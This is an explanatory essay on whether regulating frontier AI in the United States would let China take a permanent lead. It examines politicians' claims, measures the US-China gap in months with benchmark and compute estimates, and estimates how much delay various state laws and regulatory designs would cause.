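# Would regulating AI at home hand China a permanent lead?

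## The claim, who makes it and what it assumes

American politicians and technology companies often argue that regulating artificial intelligence (AI) at home would help China. The two countries build the most capable AI systems in the world, and American companies are ahead. According to the argument, a safety rule would slow American companies down while their Chinese competitors carried on as before, which would narrow the gap and might close it. Some officials add that the United States could never win back a lead lost this way. Republicans and Democrats have both used the argument, and so have lobbyists and the heads of the AI companies.

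The contest is mostly over the *frontier*, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers replace their best models every few months, so it makes sense to measure the American lead by how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. To reach the frontier, a company needs *compute*, the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run models. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so it can influence AI development in both countries. A rule for American developers may shorten the lead, while tighter limits on chip exports may lengthen it.

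### The claim in autumn 2026

In September 2026 a challenge to this argument came from within the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long essay urging developers to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

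The next day reporters in Ireland asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged a need for some regulation but offered no specifics, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On CNN that Sunday, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, ruled out a moratorium because "China will overlap us", as quoted in Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later he said, more mildly, that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and added that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

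Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already gone further than either of them. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September, as quoted in Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes his reason for refusing to slow down: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Safety rules were probably not his only target, as Bloomberg's reporters thought he was also answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

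On the same day, in Dallas, Bessent said that Chinese companies could never overtake American ones, which fits badly with the claim above. American security agencies had just accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of large-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives the developer much of the stronger model's ability without repeating all the work behind it. Bessent reasoned that distillation is like copying a classmate's homework, which never earns a higher mark than the original. El Financiero's *EU advierte que ‘no habrá pasado mañana’ si China toma delantera* (2026) reports the remark.

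### How the argument got here

Technology companies were warning about Chinese competitors before the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The law scholar Gilad Abiri recounts the episode in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) as part of a longer history of the argument.

The AI version took shape in 2023. That March an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Amodei argued against a pause in written testimony to the Senate that July, saying that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as Abiri quotes him. A month earlier Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the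 Senate, had warned that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and write the rules for AI. Schumer was launching his own framework for AI legislation, so both supporters and opponents of a law have appealed to the fear of China.

In 2025 the argument became the main case for stopping states from regulating AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred state AI regulation for ten years. Announcing a hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, said America should "outrace" China in innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) collects examples of lobbying on the same theme. The head of one trade organisation called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements for it included the line "we can't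 let China get the upper hand". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip the ban from the bill. Trump then tried other routes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a March 2026 White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

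At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law and the states were legislating without one, as Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The bill closest to a national standard is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a measure of compute. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

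Then the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Whether any of this becomes law depends heavily on Trump, who promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The new Democratic majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. For now the main federal instrument is an accord that Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes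 it as voluntary and built largely around internal and external auditors.

### Three predictions in the same words

Statements like Trump's and Johnson's cover three predictions of very different strength. The *shrinking* claim is that a rule shortens the American lead, so that Chinese models that trailed by, say, eight months now trail by six. The *overtaking* claim is that the rule delays American AI so much that Chinese models become the best in the world. The *permanence* claim adds that the United States cannot regain the lead afterwards, even if it repeals the rule and spends as much as it likes.

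Speakers tend to give reasons for the shrinking claim and then conclude the permanence claim. Trump did this in a single sentence. His reason was that America is ahead and he would like it to stay ahead, which is a reason to dislike anything that narrows the gap. But "Whoever wins AI wins" implies a contest that ends with a winner. He gave no argument that regulation would put China in front, or that China would then stay there. Johnson's "competitive edge" could mean a smaller lead or a lost one, and he used the phrase within days of saying that China would "overlap" the United States. One lobbyist in the moratorium fight supported a race to "lead the future of artificial intelligence" by complaining that a state-by-state system "will only slow us down", which is only the shrinking claim.

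Bessent stated the permanence claim openly, but the reason he gave, that China won't pause, shows only that the gap would narrow during an American pause. His Dallas remarks make a permanent Chinese lead harder to explain. If Chinese companies can only copy, a pause would let them catch up but not pull ahead, since they would have nothing better to copy. He could answer that companies that copy today may learn to lead if American companies pause for long enough. That may be right, but it is a different theory from the one about copying. In The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an international relations scholar takes the copying point further and argues that slowing AI in the United States would slow it in China too.

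None of this shows that the permanence claim is false. A president answering questions at a golf tournament doesn't have time to lay out six premises, and any he left out may still be true.

The argument also slides from one kind of rule to another. Bessent was talking about a pause, and Johnson, in his CNN interview and again two days later, about a moratorium. The FRONTIER Act deals with disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Stopping frontier training for half a year would set developers back about half a year, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how much an audit would slow them down. Anyone who uses the China argument against a particular bill has to base it on what that bill requires.

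### The argument as six premises

The table sets out the permanence claim as a case against a given rule.

| Premise | What has to be true | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The United States leads. | The best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones by some number of months. | Measuring the American lead in months |
| 2. The rule delays American developers. | They reach a given capability later than they would have without the rule. | How much delay a given rule causes |
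| 3. China does not slow to match. | Chinese developers lose less time than American ones, although they learn from American models and face rules of their own. | How far Chinese progress depends on American progress; China's own rules, its aims and the contest over adoption |
| 4. The delay exceeds the lead. | Even after subtracting the time that China loses, the delay is longer than the lead was. | Could a rule use up the lead? Worked cases |
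| 5. The United States cannot reverse the loss. | Something prevents American developers from catching up as Chinese developers had done. | What would make a lost lead permanent; Whether those conditions hold today |
| 6. The loss outweighs what the rule prevents. | The harm from losing the lead is greater than the harm the rule would have averted. | Weighing a lost lead against the harm a rule prevents |

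The shrinking claim needs only premises 1 to 3. The overtaking claim also needs premise 4, and the permanence claim adds premise 5. Premise 6 turns a prediction into a reason to reject the rule. Someone can oppose a rule on the shrinking claim alone, if the rule does little good and a shorter lead does some harm. That position is respectable and much more modest than Bessent's.

Because the premises form a chain, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each of the first five an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, is committed to a chance of about 33 per cent for the permanence claim (0.8 to the fifth power). The figures are invented, and the arithmetic doesn't settle whether the rule is worth having. A one-in-three chance of losing the lead for good would be a strong reason to drop a rule that achieved little, and even one in fifty might be enough if the loss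 were as total as Bessent says. This is the best reply that defenders of the claim have to the complaint that their argument is a long one. It depends mostly on premise 6 and on how bad the loss would be.

Premise 5 is the least familiar of the six. A lead in most technologies erodes as rivals learn, so anyone who thinks this one would last needs to explain why. One common explanation is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, the advantage of a country that gets there a few months early might grow every month, whereas an ordinary lead would stay the same size or shrink. Arbel and Tokson regard this as a potential case for a durable lead but doubt it, partly because hardware and electricity would still limit the pace. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would require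 developers to disclose and audit work on recursive self-improvement, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

The premises also don't specify what kind of lead matters. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", promised economic and military benefits to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem". A country could have the largest ecosystem without the best model if its companies, ministries and armed forces used AI more widely. When Trump says "wins AI", he may mean having the best model or the largest ecosystem.

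### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri gave an earlier, shorter breakdown of the argument in 2025. He opposes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and he identifies three assumptions behind it. The first is that moving faster through deregulation produces a durable technological lead. The second is that regulation slows innovation so much that removing it would make innovation much faster. The third is that racing ahead without safeguards brings a net strategic benefit. He thinks all three are false, and his article openly argues against deregulation.

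His assumption about drag corresponds to premise 2 and the one about net benefit to premise 6. The one about a durable lead is harder to place, because Abiri asks what America gains by dropping rules, whereas the permanence claim is about what it loses by adopting them. He answers that AI capabilities spread so fast that gaps between American and Chinese systems close within months. If so, a rule could more easily use up a lead, which supports premise 4. But a Chinese lead should also vanish quickly, which undermines premise 5 unless the contest changes in some way first. Abiri's scheme does not separately compare a rule's delay with the size of the lead, a comparison that matters a great deal to a reader assessing a specific bill.

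### Amodei's version

Amodei's position in 2026 accepts more of the China argument than his critics tend to acknowledge. He wants *pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, whether companies do it by choice or governments require it by law. He also accepts that the United States should slow down only as much as its lead allows. In 2023 he treated competition with China as a reason to reject a pause altogether, but he now treats it as a limit on how long a pause can last.

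Amodei and Trump agree that America is ahead and that falling behind China would be dangerous. Trump wants to keep the whole lead, while Amodei would give up part of it so that safety work has time to catch up. In his essay, he also calls for common safety standards among democratic governments and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. An agreement with China would presumably let everyone slow down for longer, because Chinese developers would be slowing down too.

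Some of his opponents object on grounds that have little to do with China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the call smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt by established companies to burden newer rivals with rules, and told developers frightened of their own models to slow down without asking anyone's permission. The limit Amodei accepts also has a practical problem, because it protects the lead only if somebody knows how many months long the lead is and can end the slowdown before those months run out.

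## Measuring the American lead in months

If China trails by seven months, the best Chinese model today performs about as well as the best American model did seven months ago. To measure this gap, called the *observed lead*, evaluators test models from both countries on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and combine each model's results into one score. Then they check when an American developer first released a model that scored as high as China's current best. Estimates published in 2026 ranged from zero to nine months.

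### Counting back from a score

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in a series that goes back to 2023. For each day in the series, it takes the best Chinese score and counts the time since the best American score was last no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

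The average lag is much more certain than the lag of any one model. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max, an Alibaba model from 2025, a score of 145, with a confidence interval from 140 to 153. It also reports that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval covers nearly a year of progress.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from three in its earlier count. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so this comes close to measuring the Chinese lag. The average gap in the same comparison is eight points, which at 14 points a year would be seven months of progress rather than four. The two estimates probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after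 a big American release, the gap in points is wide even though American models passed the best Chinese one only a few weeks earlier.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models for the American government. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through nine benchmarks covering cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It combined the results using item response theory, a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, and V4 came out level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

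On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 appeared to match American models only two months old. In its technical paper, however, DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Of these three figures for one model, CAISI's deserves the most weight, because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included two that are not public. CAISI belongs to a government that would like American models to be ahead, but other evaluators get similar numbers.

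In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Both lags are measured as of the day GLM-5.2 came out, when the lag is shortest. If V4 was the best Chinese model until then, the lag grew from eight months in April to ten by mid-June and then dropped to six. Epoch's daily method includes the time between releases, which a test of a new model leaves out.

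The most detailed study of cyber skills comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older American ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4 matched one released five months before. AISI also tested whether models could break into simulated networks unaided. The main one requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warns that the tested Chinese models may not soon repeat the big American jumps of April 2026, and that results on cyber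 tasks don't carry over to other skills.

More recent figures suggest a similar or slightly longer lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, reports an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. It also suggests the gap could reach nine months if American companies block distillation, but gives no source for that figure.

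| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American model, every day since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
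| Tom's Hardware, relaying Epoch | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

For general ability in late 2026, seven months is a fair central figure, and anything between four and ten is defensible.

### Why some published gaps are much smaller

Many news reports give the lead as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's advantage on a popular chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent in about a year. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that in October 2026 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead on another test, LiveBench, at a record low of 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. These small percentages do not necessarily mean that the lead has nearly gone.

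Percentage gaps between models also shrink because tests have a ceiling. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4. On a hard test where V4 solves half the tasks, GPT-5.5 would therefore solve 93 per cent. On an easy test where V4 solves 97 per cent, GPT-5.5 would solve 99.8 per cent. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 points on the hard test and less than three on the easy one. CAISI's results follow a similar pattern. On three sets of competition mathematics problems the two models were within four points of each other, and on one set they tied. On PortBench, a non-public test of translating programs between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 scored 44.

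Percentage leads in the chatbot ranking also have no fixed meaning, because its scale, like that of chess ratings, has an arbitrary zero point. The scores come from users, who compare two answers and vote for the better one. With ratings around 1,300, a 9.3 per cent lead is about 120 points, and the American model wins roughly two votes in three. A 1.7 per cent lead is about 22 points, or 53 votes in a hundred. The gap in votes did narrow between those two dates, but this may be partly because voters found it harder to tell two good answers apart.

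A different index can also give a very different percentage. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which had recently changed its method, the best American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware. That is a gap of 28 per cent, less than two months after the 3 per cent headline. Converting either figure into months requires an estimate of how fast the best scores rise on that test.

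Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Arena's ranking of text models, which is based on user votes. Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the newsletter writer scaling01 counted K3's wins on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

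UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. They asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 known software flaws, and it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target machine. The best American models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes didn't convert these results into months, and a cyber test can't establish how good K3 is at writing or general reasoning. But the results show that a model can please voters and still be well behind on demanding work.

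Download counts are even less informative. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, improved on the best previous open-weight models, yet in its first month it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek R1 had in the same period. K2 Thinking scores 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 139 for R1. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that people in Washington feel China is catching up because they mistake resources and isolated successes for capability, while evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models to be months behind.

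### Models kept in-house, and scores raised by copying

Most evaluators date a model from its public release. An American company may have been using the model internally for months by then, and if Chinese companies release theirs with less delay, the true lead is longer than the observed one. An autumn 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months for this, based on the author's personal estimate. That would turn a seven-month lead into a nine-month one. The adjustment matters most for concerns about what AI can do inside the laboratories that build it.

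Distillation could bias the score in the same direction. The developer chooses which questions to put to the stronger model, so it can raise particular skills (Center for a New American Security, CNAS, 2026). If benchmarks test those skills, the copy will look more capable than it is. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that such models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks".

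The evidence for that is mixed. V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, and 16 points behind on PortBench, whose tasks V4 cannot have seen. That looks like a copied skill failing on new material. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73 per cent on the public test and 41 on PortBench, close to V4's 74 and 44, so PortBench may simply be hard for models at this level. (GPT-5.4 mini could itself be distilled, since developers often make their small models that way.) Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, accepts that the White House's description used to fit but cites the cyber skills of GLM 5.1 as a case where it no longer does. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a reason for K3's poor results on cyber attacks. Tests that nobody outside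 the evaluator has seen are a better way to measure the lead.

### From computing power to months

The lead can also be estimated without testing any models, from the compute that each side has. Suppose the leader's compute multiplies by g every year and the follower always has 1/R as much. The leader had the follower's present amount t years ago, where g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives t = ln(R) / ln(g), and multiplying by 12 gives

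months of lead = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26. That is growth of about fourfold a year, though fivefold is a common round figure. At fivefold growth, a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of 17 months, and a sixteenfold advantage to 21 months.

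The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, starts from the same sixteenfold ratio and gets 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. Solving the formula for g shows that 13 months requires compute to grow about thirteenfold a year, far faster than anyone's hardware is growing. IFP most likely counts better software as well as more hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines *effective compute* as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If hardware grows fivefold a year and better methods make it 2.6 times as productive each year, effective compute grows thirteenfold a year.

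Software makes a large difference. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, used a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scores 19 points higher on the index.

The choice between 5 and 13 depends on what one assumes about Chinese methods. Setting g = 5 assumes that Chinese developers have the compute Americans had 21 months ago and train with the methods Americans used then. Setting g = 13 assumes that they use today's methods and are short only of hardware. The second assumption is closer to how the field works, because new techniques spread quickly. However, many of those techniques come from American laboratories, so 13 months may understate the *unaided lead*, the number of months by which Chinese models would trail if they could not learn from American ones.

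The growth factor is higher still for followers alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls after somebody first reaches it. The median estimate is sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average gives sixtyfold. Combining the sixteenfold estimate with fivefold hardware growth makes g = 80, and a sixteenfold shortage of compute then sets a follower back by less than eight months.

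| Compute ratio R | Hardware only (g = 5) | Hardware and better methods (g = 13) | Followers' rate (g = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 16 | 21 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 30 | 25 months | 16 months | 9 months |

The last column is close to the lag that Epoch and CAISI observe, as expected, since followers can copy in practice. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several other laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. The gap between the middle column and the observed seven months is one estimate of how much copying helps China.

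In each column, every doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months, about five with g = 5 and about three with g = 13. The formula also assumes that the ratio stays constant and that both sides spend their compute in the same way. A Chinese company that put a larger share of its chips into one training run would do better than the formula predicts.

### Where the compute ratio is heading

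IFP's sixteenfold ratio compares the top American laboratories with the Chinese ones and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It covers a single point in time, but Epoch's estimates for individual training runs give some idea of the trend. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), Alibaba's Qwen3 (April 2025), Z.ai's GLM-4.6 (September 2025) and Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) were each trained with between 3 and 5 × 10^24 operations, so the compute behind many of the best Chinese models hardly grew for most of a year. DeepSeek-V3 used about an eighth as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading American model of 2024, and Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5.

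These comparisons are weak evidence that the ratio widened in 2025. Epoch labels its figures for both American models speculative, and the result depends on which models are compared. GPT-5 used about four times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, for which Epoch's estimate is also speculative, while Grok 4 used more than a hundred times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking. Chinese developers have also scaled up since. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 according to scaling01, and probably took far more compute than K2.

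China's own chip production has not closed the gap. Huawei can design chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, but it relied on wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which American sanctions put mostly out of reach. *Why America Wins*, a forecast to 2027 by the AI Futures Project, concluded that Chinese factories would not replace those wafers quickly enough to matter by then. In Tom's Hardware's comparison of newer chips, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 50 quadrillion when running models. The difference in memory is smaller, 144 gigabytes against 288, so the disadvantage per chip depends on the work. Chinese companies can make up some of it by using more chips, if they can get and pay for them. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Chan names both limited capital and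 export controls as reasons Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of compute.

Renting chips has been the easier route for Chinese companies, but it began to close in autumn 2026, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on how data centres elsewhere in Asia rent capacity to them. Tom's Hardware cites reports that computing capacity in the region now stands idle and that Z.ai has delayed its model releases. If the ratio rose from 16 to 30 as a result, the lead would grow by about three months under the formula with g = 13, and by less at the rate that followers achieve in practice.

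## How much delay a given rule causes

To judge a rule against a lead of about seven months, we need to know its *delay*, which is how many months later American developers reach a given capability because of the rule. The delay depends mainly on how the rule works. A disclosure or testing rule gives developers extra work. A release hold keeps a finished model off the market for a time, a cap limits the compute or the AI-run research behind the next model, and a pause stops training altogether. The frontier laws that American states have passed so far all deal with disclosure and testing.

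### What the laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of the work on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. By the day they release a new model, they must publish a report on its uses, its restrictions and the results of their risk assessments. The model cards that leading developers already publish can serve as this report. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models.

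No official has to approve a model before a company trains or releases it. The rule most likely to cause a long delay is the requirement that a company comply with its published framework. If a company has promised not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, it is legally required to keep that promise. But each company decides what to promise and can weaken the promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

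New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which amounts to a hold with no time limit. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments the following March removed that ban and the requirement for a yearly outside audit, and brought most of the Act into line with California's law.

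Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether each large developer follows its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor reviews past conduct, so developers don't have to wait for the result before releasing a model.

| State law | Applies from | Time to report a serious incident | Outside audit | Registration |
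|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | 72 hours | None | Every two years, with a fee |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly | Yearly, with a fee |

All three laws shorten the reporting time to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in imminent danger. Registration is the only step a large developer must complete before operating a frontier model in New York or Illinois. It involves a fee and a form listing company names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file in New York faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

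The European Union's AI Act also applies to American companies that offer their models there. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) summarises its duties for general-purpose models. Developers have had to document new models since August 2025. If a model poses a "systemic risk", they must also assess the risks, report incidents and carry out adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. Regulators have been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

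### The price of testing

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such duties in 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on similar work, and compared that with a likely training cost of $25 billion to $75 billion for OpenAI's GPT-6. On those figures, testing would add at most 0.1% to the training cost.

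Alexander then asked people at AI companies whether this seemed right. They said most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 per cent of training costs. He guessed "maybe another 1%" for the next round of demands, which he expected to be external audits and technology for checking where chips are. Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, so part of that second round has already arrived.

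The 1 per cent is therefore an informal guess by a few insiders, and no company's accounts stand behind it. It is still useful, because the compute formula from the previous section turns it into time. If a rule costs a developer a share f of its compute, and compute grows by a factor g each year, then

delay in days = 365 × ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(g)

| Share of compute lost | Delay at fivefold yearly growth | Delay at thirteenfold growth |
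|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 24 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 5 months | 3 months |

The thirteenfold column applies if the rule doesn't restrict research on better training methods. Fivefold growth gives longer delays, so it is the more cautious assumption for someone defending a rule.

A 2 per cent cost would reduce Alexander's tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8 times. He also considered being wrong by a factor of ten, with ten rules that each cost 10 per cent. Compounded, those rules would leave 35 per cent of the original compute, a delay of nearly eight months if compute grows fivefold a year. That delay is not trivial, but no published estimate puts the cost of any of the state laws near a tenth of a training budget.

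The formula treats every burden as lost compute, but some rules also make companies wait. This weakness matters more than the choice of growth rate. If an outside tester needs three weeks with a finished model, and the company may not release it until the tester is done, the release is delayed by three weeks however little the test costs. Alexander's contacts counted delay as one of the main burdens, and a percentage of the training bill doesn't measure it well. California's law avoids most of this problem by letting the developer schedule its own assessments.

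### Holds, caps and pauses

A release hold delays public access to a model more than it delays research. During the hold, the developer can use the finished model internally and train its successor. A 30-day hold therefore delays each model's public release by 30 days, but the delays don't accumulate from one model to the next. The developer also loses a month of revenue and user feedback, which may slow research indirectly.

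A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 already lets developers submit a model for a voluntary 30-day cyber review before release, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. That same month, Amodei endorsed binding tests, with a government power to block unsafe releases.

A hold can last much longer if nobody knows what the regulator wants. Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork had become standard. An American licensing system might also be slowest for the first models to go through it.

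Caps work differently because they slow growth. If a law froze the largest permitted training run at its current size, while better methods went on making compute 2.6 times as productive each year (the previous section's estimate), effective compute would grow 2.6-fold a year instead of thirteenfold. Progress would run at ln(2.6) / ln(13), or 37 per cent, of its former speed, and developers would fall another seven and a half months behind their old schedule every year. The delay might be longer, since finding better methods also takes compute.

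The delay from a cap on AI-run research depends on how much AI speeds research up. If AI systems made it twice as fast, a complete ban on using them would delay research by six months a year. If they made it 10 per cent faster, the delay would be about one month a year. The disclosure and audits in Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act would be a much lighter requirement.

The delay from a full pause may be shorter than the pause, because new chips keep arriving and researchers can keep thinking about methods. The first training run afterwards can then be larger than the one they postponed. The delay may also be longer than the pause if staff leave or training is slow to restart.

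### Delay that keeps growing

A rule that takes 2 per cent of a developer's compute every year puts the developer five days behind schedule in the first year and still only five days behind in the tenth, because its compute still grows fivefold annually from a slightly lower starting point. The share of compute the rule takes may even fall over time, since a testing team with a fixed budget of $25 million takes up less and less of a growing training budget.

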